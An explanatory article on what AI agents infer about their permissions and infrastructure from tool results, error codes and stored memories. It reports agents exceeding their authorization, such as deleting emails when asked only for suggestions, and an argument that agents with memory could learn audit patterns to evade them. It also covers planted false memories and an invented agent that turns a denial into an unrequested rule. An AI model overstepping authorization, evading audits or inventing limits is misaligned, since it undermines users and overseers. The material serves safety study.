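# What AI agents can infer about permissions and infrastructure from remembered tool results

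## AI agents, their permissions and their memory

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading their results and choosing the next call. Some tools run commands on a computer; others search files, query a database or contact an outside service. A tool result is whatever the tool returns, including errors and refusals. When the agent works on a company's software and servers, much of what it gets back has little to do with the task, such as a file path that contains a colleague's username, a warning about too many requests, the version number of a database or a "permission denied" message.

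Each such detail is a trace, meaning it carries some information about the system that produced it. An agent can rarely learn much from one trace, but it can record many and combine them into a system map, a set of beliefs (right or wrong) about its permissions and how the infrastructure around it fits together. An agent with an accurate map wastes fewer calls on actions that will fail, and its operators may discover from its records that it needs fewer permissions than it has. The map also gives an agent the information it would need to get around a restriction.

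### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

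*How the agent loop works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, then reruns the tests and reports that they all pass. Every step after the first depends on an earlier result.

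Access denials, the responses saying that the system does not permit an attempted action, also reach the model as tool results. When the program blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The denial is therefore an input to the model's next decision, just as the contents of a file would be.

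All of this accumulates in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window does not reset between steps of a session, so the model may still be able to read a denial from an hour ago. Whether any of this remains available after the session ends depends on the agent's memory.

### Credentials, sandboxes and least privilege

An agent's permissions are mostly set outside the model. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder describe access control as a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. This description is still useful for agents, which possess credentials such as passwords, keys or access tokens. The system checks the credential but not the agent's task, so it can't tell apart two agents with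 the same key, and it may respond differently to one agent depending on which of its keys it uses. The permission boundary separates the actions that the system allows with the agent's credentials from those it blocks.

A sandbox is another barrier, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, for instance by limiting the folders it can write to or cutting off the network. Codex describes its sandbox near the start of the prompt and adds a new message if the settings change partway through. This is an example of declared permissions, which are limits that the agent's operators state rather than limits that the agent infers. The declaration covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and Bolin notes that tools from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. An agent with an accurate declaration in its prompt can therefore still run into a restriction that nobody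 mentioned.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Operators can instead ask a person to approve each action, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of such requests, and Anthropic reports that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Both problems encourage operators to give agents broad permissions and leave them unsupervised.

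Least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder list, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. The principle applies just as well to an agent that makes ordinary mistakes as to a hostile one.

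Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, argues that least privilege at the level of the individual task is not achievable at scale, because organisations grant permissions by role but assign work by task, and tasks change by the hour while roles change slowly. For example, an account on a software release system may have the power to cancel any job in a project when the current ticket covers a single pipeline. Kanchi provides no measurements to support this claim about how organisations behave, and exempts agents that operators sandbox tightly for each task. The weaker claim, that agents on shared infrastructure often hold more permissions than their current task needs, seems safe enough.

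### Permission and authorization

If an agent's permissions are usually broader than its task, an action's success does not show that anyone wanted it. Authorization is what the responsible people have allowed the agent to do, which can be narrower than what the system technically permits.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between what a system permits and what a user authorizes. In its example, a user called Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The mail system allows all of these actions, and Emily loses nothing important because the deleted messages are promotions. The deletions are still unauthorized, because she asked only for suggestions.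 The agents tested in the paper went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

Kanchi puts the distinction in set notation. Let *P* be the actions that the system permits and *D* the actions that the instructions assign, with *D* contained in *P*. A violation is an action that changes something and lies in *P* but outside *D*. Access control cannot prevent violations, because the system permits every action in *P*. Overreach is the broader term for any action beyond the agent's authorization, whether by mistake or knowingly. The notation leaves out requests for actions that the system blocks, which people sometimes make in practice because they do not know the access rules or because the rules are out of date. A denial therefore shows that the system does not permit an action, but not that everyone with a say in the matter opposes it.

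The vocabulary in this area is easy to misread. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, to "authorize" is to grant access within the system, which is close to what permission means above. But they define an "unauthorized" act as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" against the constraints the system enforces. The intruder they describe may be an otherwise legitimate user.

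*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking consequential actions at the point of execution, arguing that role instructions may steer a model but do not create an enforceable boundary. Its example is a research agent that is technically able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place one. Permission and authorization would coincide if such checks captured everything people had in mind, but someone would have to write down the limits of each task in a form that software can test, and Emily gave her instruction as a sentence of ordinary English.

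In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks a coding agent's actions and tries to infer authorization from what the user writes. Anthropic instructs this model to judge strictly by the user's prompt and to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Applied literally, this rule would forbid almost everything, since users don't list every file an agent should open. In practice, the product allows file reads and edits inside the project without this review and applies the rule to actions that could do more damage.

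When an agent's tool calls succeed or are denied, the results are evidence about its permissions, but very poor evidence about what it is authorized to do. Emily's agent could have accurately recorded that deletion works in her inbox, but that would not have justified deleting anything.

### What memory adds

Agent memory is any record from earlier work that the agent can read later, such as a transcript, a summary, a notes file or a searchable store. Researchers usually sort it with categories borrowed from psychology. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) both distinguish these four:

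- Working memory is what the agent is currently handling, in practice the contents of its context window.
- Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, including what the agent did and what came back.
- Semantic memory is general knowledge detached from any occasion. In Du's example, a user's corrections on three separate dates turn into a record that the user prefers to write the day before the month.
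- Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do something, which an agent may store as a script that it can run again.

An agent can store the same experience as an episodic record, such as "On Tuesday a delete command on the orders table returned a permission error", or as a semantic one, such as "this account cannot delete". The semantic version is shorter and easier to use, but it omits the date and the table and may be broader than the event supports.

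Du writes the agent loop with memory as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent has an input *x*, such as a tool result. The function *R* retrieves whatever seems relevant from the memory *M*, and the model π chooses an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved material and its current goals *g*. The function *U* then updates the memory with the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. This update carries a tool result into later work. Du compares *M* to the "belief state" in the theory of decisions under partial observation, where a decision-maker cannot see the true state of the world and acts on a summary of what it has observed. The comparison suits permissions well because an agent rarely sees the access rules themselves, only what happened when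 it tried something.

A single denial can have many causes, including a missing permission, an expired key or a temporary fault. An agent that remembers its tool results can rule out some of these by comparing the denial with results from other tasks and weeks, such as a success the week before or an error from another tool that mentions the same server. Without memory, the agent may work around the denial in one session and meet it again the next week with no record of the first.

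Du's everyday example of forgetting is a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the code every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build the Friday before. Du also reports that on MemoryArena, a test built from interdependent tasks across several sessions, replacing an agent that actively manages its memory with one that relies on a long context window alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. These figures do not measure how well an agent works out its permissions.

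Remembered permissions also go stale, a problem much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an authority check, because someone must update that result whenever the authority changes. If an agent notes "no write access" in a file, the administrator who later grants that access may not know the note exists.

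### DeChant's argument about situational awareness

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that episodic memory changes what an agent can know about its own situation. He uses "situational awareness" to mean a model's ability to connect its general knowledge of the world with the details of its own circumstances. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean a model's knowledge of whether it is deployed or being tested.

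DeChant claims that a model without episodic memory can have only a very limited form of such awareness, because it does not know what it has done, which environments it has seen or which tasks it has completed. With episodic memory, it can learn about the people it deals with, the work it does and the settings in which it does it. It can also learn its own capabilities and limitations, and DeChant argues that some of this knowledge can come only from observing and later recalling its own successes and failures. Knowledge of what a credential can and cannot do closely fits this description.

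An agent that notices patterns across events that look unremarkable one at a time can plan better and so perform its assigned tasks better. The same ability is dangerous if the agent is misaligned (it pursues goals that its developers did not intend) or if a malicious person directs it. Such an agent could learn regularities in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to evade the audits.

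DeChant argues for this without having tested any agents, and he suggests that researchers build datasets to compare models with and without episodic memory. The closest data in his paper concern a different risk, deception. In another group's simulation, GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally strategically deceived about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. However, a scratchpad used within a single task is a poor proxy for memory of past events.

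The argument is strongest for an agent that starts every session blank and receives no description of its surroundings. It is weaker when the prompt declares the agent's permissions, because this can replace some of what the agent would otherwise have to learn from experience. It is also weaker in long sessions, because an agent that has made hundreds of calls already has a history in its context window. The argument is still plausible for knowledge that no prompt supplies and no single session reveals. DeChant also argues that operators can withhold an agent's own history more easily than facts about the world, which are all over the internet. His four principles for the design of memory build on that control.

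### An invented example

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A maintenance agent works on a small company's systems for three weeks. It receives work one ticket at a time and keeps a notes file that it can read in later sessions. Its credentials give it the following permissions.

| System | What the company uses it for | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Stores the company's software | Write |
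| Staging database | Holds test data for trying out changes | Delete |
| Production database | Holds the live customer data | Only read |
| Billing service | Charges customers | Nothing (no access) |

Nobody tells the agent these limits, so it must infer its permissions from what it reads and tries. Codex, by contrast, starts with at least a partial description of its sandbox.

On the first Monday, the agent receives a ticket to remove some old test orders from the staging database, and the deletion succeeds. The same credential would also let it empty every other table there, including one that another team filled for its own tests, although no ticket has authorized that. A few days later, the agent receives a ticket to correct a customer's address in the production database. Someone has authorized this change, but the database returns an error.

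## What a single tool result reveals about the system

The production database returned the error "permission denied for table customers", so the agent can conclude that its request reached a database, that the database accepted its login and that the correction did not go through. The account does lack permission to edit customer records at this company, but the error alone doesn't quite establish that. A command that finds a customer by name and changes the address usually needs permission to both read and write to the table, and the message is the same whichever permission is missing. The error is also very weak evidence about other tables and no evidence about the staging database.

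The agent sees only what its tool passes on, and some tools reduce a detailed response to "request failed". Some refusals originate outside the remote system. For example, a sandbox that blocks network access can cause an error that looks much like a fault in the remote system.

### Denials from web services

Many services that agents use communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol, which gives every response a three-digit status code. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as *RFC 9110*, defines the main codes. Codes from 400 to 499 mean that the request seems to be at fault. Codes from 500 to 599 mean that the server failed to fulfil an apparently valid request, so an agent should not read them as denials.

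A 401 (Unauthorized) response means that the request lacked valid credentials. If the agent sent none, it learns only that the resource requires some. If it sent a key, the server refused that key, perhaps because it had expired. Despite its name, a 401 is not evidence about what anyone has authorized the agent to do. The response must include a "challenge", which identifies a way of logging in and sometimes names a "realm", the group of resources that a credential covers. A realm name, such as "simple" or "apps" in an example from the IETF standard, suggests that the operators manage some resources together, but according to the standard, a client does not necessarily know how far a realm extends.

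A 403 (Forbidden) response means that the server understood the request but refuses to fulfil it. If the request carried credentials, the server considers them insufficient, which is the most direct indication of permissions that HTTP provides. Under the standard, however, the reason may be unrelated to the credentials. Some servers return a 403 to any request from outside a list of approved network addresses, and others return it when a client exceeds a quota. *The Purpose Declined HTTP Status Code* (Nottingham, 2026) proposes a separate code for requests that a server denies because of their declared purpose.

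The server may explain a 403 in the body of the response. In an example from MDN's reference page *403 Forbidden*, a request to delete a user fails with the message "Deleting users requires the 'admin' role." Unlike the code alone, this message shows that the service assigns roles and strongly suggests that the agent's credential lacks the admin role, though the agent can't tell whether having that role would be enough for the request to succeed.

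After a 403, the HTTP standard advises clients not to repeat the request automatically with the same credentials, but allows them to try different ones. This rule covers only the protocol, so an agent that holds a second key still needs authorization to use it for the task.

A 404 (Not Found) response is more ambiguous. It means that the server either did not find the resource or will not disclose whether it exists. The standard explicitly allows a server to hide a forbidden resource by answering 404 instead of 403. The agent can therefore be sure only that its request did not retrieve the resource. The address may contain a typo, someone may have deleted the resource, or it may exist and be off limits. A 404 also doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary, while a different code, 410 (Gone), means the resource has probably been removed permanently. Caches, which store responses for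 reuse, may keep a 404 by default, so the agent may receive one after the original cause no longer applies. An agent that notes "this invoice does not exist" after a 404 records a stronger claim than the response supports.

Two other codes are easy to mistake for a denial of access to the resource. A 405 (Method Not Allowed) means the resource does not support the type of operation, and the response must list the types it does support. An agent that gets a 405 when it tries to delete something learns about the service's design but little about its own permissions. A 407 (Proxy Authentication Required) comes from a proxy, an intermediary that relays requests. It shows that the proxy exists and requires its own login, but the resource behind it may be open to the agent.

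### Errors from the file system

On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, "no such file or directory" usually means that some part of the path is missing. This may be the file itself, a folder above it or the target of a link. If the path was relative, the agent may be in the wrong folder. In a sandbox, the file may exist on the machine but outside the part the agent can see. The same error can also appear when an agent runs a script that exists, because the program needed to run it is missing.

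An agent can get a "permission denied" error whether or not the file exists. To open a file, it needs permission on the file itself and permission to pass through every folder in the path. If it can't pass through one of those folders, the system returns "permission denied" for every path below that folder, including paths to files that don't exist. If it can pass through all of them, it can tell a protected file from a missing one, which returns "no such file", because ordinary file systems don't report forbidden files as missing the way some web servers do with a 404.

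Deleting a file on these systems depends mainly on the permissions of the folder that contains it, so an agent that fails to delete a file may still be able to edit it. A "read-only file system" error means that no account can currently write to that disk or folder tree through that path, so an agent that records the error as a limit of its own account has misidentified the cause.

### Denial messages from a cloud provider

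Cloud providers can return far more detailed denials. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* describes a common format that identifies the user, the action, the resource and the reason. The reason is either an explicit denial, where a policy (a set of access rules) forbids the action, or an implicit denial, where no policy forbids or allows the action and AWS blocks it by default.

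An explicit denial suggests that someone decided to block the action, though perhaps with a broad rule written years before the agent existed. An implicit denial might also reflect a decision, but it might equally mean that nobody thought about the action when setting up the account.

The message often includes the type of policy responsible, which gives some idea of how widely the restriction applies. A service control policy can apply to many accounts in an organisation, so other users may well meet the same limit. A session policy applies to one period of temporary access, and a later session may have a different one. A permissions boundary sets the maximum permissions of one user or role (a role is a set of permissions that users or programs can take on temporarily). This AWS feature is much narrower than a permission boundary in the general sense.

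AWS added the policy type to its access denied messages in 2021. In early 2026, according to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, it began adding the identifier of the exact policy, but only when the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy. An agent that receives the identifier can tell an administrator which policy blocked it, but it does not learn what conditions would satisfy that policy, because the message omits the policy's contents.

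Even these messages are incomplete. If several types of policy deny the same request, AWS includes only one of them in the message, so the action may still fail after an administrator removes that restriction. Some services do not use the format, and AWS is adding the identifiers gradually across services and regions. A policy may therefore have caused the denial even if the message does not mention one. Expired temporary credentials and badly signed requests can also cause access denied errors.

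The identifiers in an error message also reveal information about the system. In one of AWS's examples, a role called ReadOnly requests details of database snapshots (saved copies of a database), and a service control policy blocks it. The message contains the account number, role name, region and the number of a second account, which owns the policy. AWS generates the account numbers and region names, so the agent can rely on them. A person chose the name ReadOnly, and it is a poor guide to the role's permissions here because viewing snapshot details is a form of reading. The resource in the message ends in an asterisk, which stands for any snapshot, so the agent cannot conclude that a snapshot exists.

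### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests that a client can make in a given time. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines the code 429 (Too Many Requests) for responses to clients that exceed the limit. The response may include a Retry-After field, which gives the time to wait before another request. In the document's example, a website allows each logged-in user 50 requests per hour and sends a Retry-After of 3,600 seconds.

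A 429 normally means that too many requests were made, not that the agent lacks permission, but another client's requests may have used up the limit. The standard does not define how a server identifies a user or counts requests, and a server may count them for a single resource or across a group of servers. If an agent shares a key with the company's software build system, the server may treat the two as one user, and the agent may receive a 429 after three requests of its own. If the agent then records a limit of three requests, it will work far more slowly than necessary whenever the build system is idle.

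Many servers publish their quotas in the headers of their responses (the fields that accompany the content), but there is no agreed format. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose one, which was still a draft in May 2026. It has two fields:

- `RateLimit-Policy: "burst";q=100;w=60,"daily";q=1000;w=86400` describes the policy, here 100 requests per 60 seconds and 1,000 requests per day.
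- `RateLimit: "default";r=50;t=30` describes the current state, here 50 requests available for the next 30 seconds.

The draft treats the figures as hints, even though they look exact. A server may reject a request while quota remains or serve one after it runs out. If the response also contains a Retry-After field, the client must follow that instead. The server may also omit some limits. In one of the draft's examples, a client has used 4,900 of its 5,000 daily requests, and the server can report the remaining 100 but leave out an hourly limit of 1,000 that also applies.

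Inferring other users' activity from these numbers is risky. Suppose the quota is 100 requests per minute and the agent has sent 41, so it expects 59 to remain, but the server reports 20. The missing 39 could be requests from other users who share the quota, or a proxy could have resent some of the agent's requests without notifying it. In the draft's example, which uses these numbers, the server lowered the figure because it was short of capacity. The draft also allows for a "partition key", a code that identifies the share of capacity a request counts against. The key can help an agent tell quotas apart, provided the operators document how they generate it.

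Polli and colleagues define separate error types for an exceeded quota, a temporary loss of capacity and an abnormal pattern of requests. Waiting is a reasonable response to the first two. The third means that the server has detected behaviour that may be accidental or malicious, so an agent would do better to stop and tell its operators than to wait and carry on as before.

### Paths, host names, version strings and environment variables

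A tool result can also contain details unrelated to whether the call succeeded. When the maintenance agent deletes the test orders, the output includes the path of a log file, `/home/priya/order-import/staging/load.log`. On many Linux systems, `/home` contains one folder per user, so this path suggests a user called priya, a project that imports orders and a staging version of it. Opening the log would confirm that the file exists, but the other inferences depend on naming conventions. Priya may have left the company, and her colleagues may still run the import from her old folder.

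Host names, which identify computers on a network, often contain even more information. A name such as `orders-db-prod-2` suggests a production database for orders and at least one other machine like it, though the other machine may no longer exist. Administrators also reuse machines without renaming them, and several names can lead to the same machine. The part of a name that gives the deployment stage (development, testing or live use) deserves the most caution, because an agent that trusts an outdated "test" label may delete live data.

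A version string such as "PostgreSQL 14.9" suggests which features a database has and how old the installation is. It is a less reliable guide to security flaws, because Linux distributors often add security fixes to an older version without changing its main version number. Software that looks outdated may therefore have all the relevant fixes. The string may also describe a proxy in front of the service, or be text that an administrator chose to display.

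Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. If a tool prints `DEPLOY_STAGE=staging`, the agent knows that the process had this setting, but not that any software reads it. Someone may have copied the setting from another project, and the program may take its real configuration from a file. Even if its value is blank, a variable called `BILLING_API_URL` suggests that the software contacts a billing service. Some variables contain passwords or keys, but finding a password or key in a tool result does not authorize the agent to use it.

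### Successful results

A successful result usually establishes more about permissions than a denial does, because it has fewer possible explanations. If an agent deletes a row from a table and the row is gone, the agent's credential allowed it to delete that row at that moment. The agent probably could have deleted a similar row too, although some databases set different permissions for different rows.

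An agent still has to check what succeeded. A 200 (OK) means that the request succeeded, but a 202 (Accepted) means only that the server has taken the request for later processing, and Fielding notes that the server may still disallow it during processing. HTTP has no way to send a corrected status code afterwards, so an agent that stores "accepted" as "allowed" may remember a permission it never had. A 203 (Non-Authoritative Information) indicates that a proxy changed the content, so the agent learns that there is a proxy and that it has not seen the original.

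Empty results are even harder to interpret. A search may return no records because none match, or because the service filters out records that the agent's credential doesn't give it access to. A delete command can also delete nothing and return no error. In both cases the tool reports success, so the agent may wrongly note that the records do not exist or that it has deleted them.

### Traces from the invented example

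The maintenance agent collects several more results in its first two weeks. It requests an invoice that a ticket mentions, and the billing service returns a 404. The code repository, whose quota the agent unknowingly shares with the company's build system, returns a 429 with a Retry-After of 60 seconds. The table shows what the agent could infer from each result if it had no others.

| Trace | Firm conclusion | Tentative conclusion | Common misreading |
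|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion of test orders in staging succeeds, and the rows are gone | The credential could delete those rows at that time | It can delete other rows in the same table | The agent may delete anything in staging that looks unused |
| "Permission denied for table customers" in production | The database refused this command from this account | The account cannot change customer records | The account cannot write to any database |
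| 404 from the billing service | The request did not retrieve the invoice | The invoice is missing, or the service is hiding it | The invoice does not exist |
| 429 from the code repository, with a Retry-After of 60 seconds | The server is limiting requests and gives a wait of 60 seconds | Another program shares the quota | The agent has lost its access, or its own requests used up the quota |
| The path `/home/priya/order-import/staging/load.log` in the output | The output contained this path | A user called priya set up an import of orders into staging | Priya currently runs the import and can approve changes to it |
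| The host name `orders-db-prod-2` in an error | The error contained this name | The machine holds live order data, and there is a similar machine | The other machine is a spare copy, so mistakes on this one are harmless |
| The version string "PostgreSQL 14.9" | Some component reported this version | The database runs this version | The database lacks every security fix released since |
| `DEPLOY_STAGE=staging` in a tool's output | The process had this setting | The process works with test data | Nothing that the process does can affect customers |

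## How tool results are stored, summarised and deleted

The maintenance agent can use these results in a later session only if something stores them, and most systems store a shorter version. Suppose the failed address correction happened on 3 March and the tool logged in with a credential called token A. The agent writes in its notes file, "On 3 March, with token A, a write to production was forbidden." A week later it tidies the file and shortens the line to "production is read-only". The next time, it moves the line into a list of rules as "never write to production".

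| Stored text | Date | Credential | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command and the error "permission denied for table customers" | 3 March | Token A, if the tool logs it | One command on one table |
| "On 3 March, with token A, a write to production was forbidden" | 3 March | Token A | An unspecified write to production |
| "Production is read-only" | Lost | Lost | Every write to production, by anyone |
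| "Never write to production" | Lost | Lost | Every write to production, by anyone, from now on |

The agent's account can only read production, so "production is read-only" is close to true for this agent today. It is false of the database itself, because the company's software writes orders to it, and it will become false for the agent if an administrator extends its access. The last version also turns a database error into an instruction that nobody at the company gave, when someone had authorized the address correction. An agent that reads the line a month later can't tell it apart from a rule its operators wrote.

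*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for a related failure in consolidation, when a system merges or rewrites its memories. The rewriting erases the differences between sources that limit what a memory may authorize. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, and labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. That research is mainly about memories that allow too much. The maintenance agent could create such a memory by shortening "a ticket asked for the deletion of old test orders in staging" to "delete old data in staging".

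### Transcripts and summaries

A full transcript preserves the exact command and error, though it may omit the credential if the tool adds it where the model can't see it. DeChant argues that agents won't reread their whole history because processing it again at every step is inefficient, an agent may eventually run for decades, and models perform worse on very long inputs.

Most long-running agents therefore use compaction. The program pauses the agent, a model writes a summary of the conversation, and the summary replaces the original. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex among the products that do this. Systems often compact well before the context window is full, as *Slipstream* (2026) notes, because performance declines as the context grows. For the rest of the session, the model no longer sees what the summary omits, according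 to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), unless the program has saved it somewhere and the agent looks it up.

*RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with compaction, includes the full text of a compaction prompt. The prompt calls for a concise summary of progress, key decisions, important constraints or observations, next steps and any critical data. It has no instruction to record the date of an observation or the credential used to make it. The program also keeps the original task and the agent's latest action with its result, so a denial from two steps earlier is kept only if the summary includes it.

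Summaries can also add information that wasn't in the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summarising model may therefore invent a plan, which the agent later can't distinguish from something it observed. If a summary contains "production is read-only, so request a new token", the first half comes from an error message and the second may have no source. The proposed remedy is to check the summary against the history while the history is still available, and to remove unsupported entries.

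*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well summaries preserve "side constraints", a user's instructions about how a task should proceed. In its example, the summary omits such a constraint and restates the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. No setting retained more than 28.6% of the constraints that arose naturally in coding work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an average retention of 17% across the test suite and reports that extracting the constraints in a separate pass preserved most of them.

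These figures are for users' instructions. Denials may be kept more often, since a summary of progress has to mention whatever blocked it. The date and credential are probably dropped more often because they rarely affect the next step.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction had little effect on task performance. For two models with context windows of a million tokens (short pieces of text), performance was nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. Saving the full earlier context to a file did not consistently improve performance. Both sets of results can be right, because an agent can finish a task after losing an instruction to ask first, and a benchmark that scores only the finished task would not detect the loss.

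### Notes files and repeated rewriting

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is Microsoft's agent for investigating and fixing faults in cloud systems. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the agent evaluates each conversation 30 minutes after the last message and stores the symptoms, the steps that worked, the root cause and the pitfalls to avoid. When it later investigates a fault, it first looks at past sessions on the same resource. Each "session insight" links to the conversation that produced it, so a person can trace a stored pitfall to the original error.

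The agent also writes knowledge files during its conversations, organised by topic rather than by date. One of them, `overview.md`, is added to the prompt at the start of every conversation and has a budget of about 2,000 characters. Microsoft gives "This service can't scale past 10 replicas due to quota limits" as an example of an insight worth saving (replicas are copies of a service that run side by side). An administrator may be able to get the quota raised, but the example includes neither a date nor the name of the quota. When the agent updates a file, it merges in new information and removes anything outdated or incorrect, but it has little basis for judging whether an undated line is still current. Microsoft mentions source links for session insights but not for these files.

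Repeatedly merging memories can make them less reliable even when the original material is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract puzzles it could solve without memory. The model updated a set of written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available throughout. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%, whereas it stayed at 100% when the model wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the puzzles. One cause they identify is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies, as the maintenance agent did when it dropped token A.

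The decline also affected agents with full control over their own memory. Over 400 steps, agents built on four recent models all improved at first, then fell 10 to 22 percentage points from their peaks, although the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory (48% against 40%). Raw records of past attempts worked about as well as the rewritten lessons in most comparisons, but they grow without limit, so an agent that runs for years can't rely on them alone.

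A wrong lesson can also return after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a lesson shapes an agent's actions, and the agent then draws the same lesson from the record of those actions. For example, the maintenance agent might note "never write to production" and hand every ticket that requires it to a person. If someone then deleted the note, the transcripts would still contain weeks of these handovers, and the agent could easily infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with this loop but do not prove it.

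The paper's alternative is to store only the attempts and their outcomes, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. In the paper's tests with three models in three simulated environments, this method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations.

### A study of adding and deleting memories

Many agents keep past tasks in a searchable store and retrieve the ones that most resemble the current task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what to add to such a store and what to delete from it. They used three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one that plans a car's path (2,000 tasks) and one that classifies network attacks (1,200 tasks). Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples, and most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

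The researchers compared a fixed memory with three ways of adding to it. The agent could store every task, only those that a language model judged successful, or only those that passed a strict check. The strict check, which stood in for a human reviewer, compared each output with the known answer. The variant in the last row of the table adds a deletion rule, which removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average.

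| What the memory keeps | Health records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success rate (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial examples only | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Tasks that pass the strict check | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |
| As above, minus records with poor results | 42.65 | 51.81 | 67.67 |

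Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, though only slightly in the third. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the "experience-following property", an agent's tendency to produce a similar output when a new task closely resembles a stored one, whether or not the stored output was right. If the stored output was wrong and the system also stores the new one, the mistake spreads to later tasks, which they call error propagation. To measure this, they reran the driving agent with correct answers in place of its own stored outputs. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgment, but closed after roughly 2,000 tasks with the strict check.

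The other problem they describe is misaligned experience replay, in which a stored task looks relevant but is a poor guide to the current one. The deletion rule tended to remove such records. An example involving permissions would be a record of an old attempt to correct an address with token A. The record resembles a new ticket almost word for word but is of little use if the agent now has token B.

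Deletion worked less well when the judge was unreliable. With the language model as judge, the same rule cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. Permission memories are particularly hard to judge this way because, if the maintenance agent obeys a false note and reports that it lacks access, a reviewer may well accept that as the correct outcome. Deleting rarely retrieved records caused only small losses in these experiments, but it could remove the record of a denial that matters at the end of each financial year.

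Work from 2026 mostly supports the finding that agents follow bad memories. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it, and traced 52% of the failures to the agent following a memory item, usually a wrong one. *MemDoctor* (2026) corrupted the memory of an agent that handles images and text. Distorted records raised its failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer.

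The two studies that favour raw records appear to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' poor results for storing everything. Differences in the quality of the stored records probably explain much of this. Many of Zhang and colleagues' tests used attempts that had succeeded or came with correct solutions, while Xiong and colleagues' unfiltered memory also contained wrong answers. An accurately recorded denial is useful evidence about permissions even though the task failed, and a filter that keeps only successes would discard it.

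### Planted memories and MemLineage

An outsider with no access to a memory store may still be able to plant a false memory in it. The agent reads a web page, document or message that the outsider controls, saves part of it, and retrieves it weeks later as if it were the agent's own knowledge. The false memory might contain the wrong address for a service or a false record that an account has approval for some action. Summaries make this worse because the agent writes them itself, and they may not show where the content came from.

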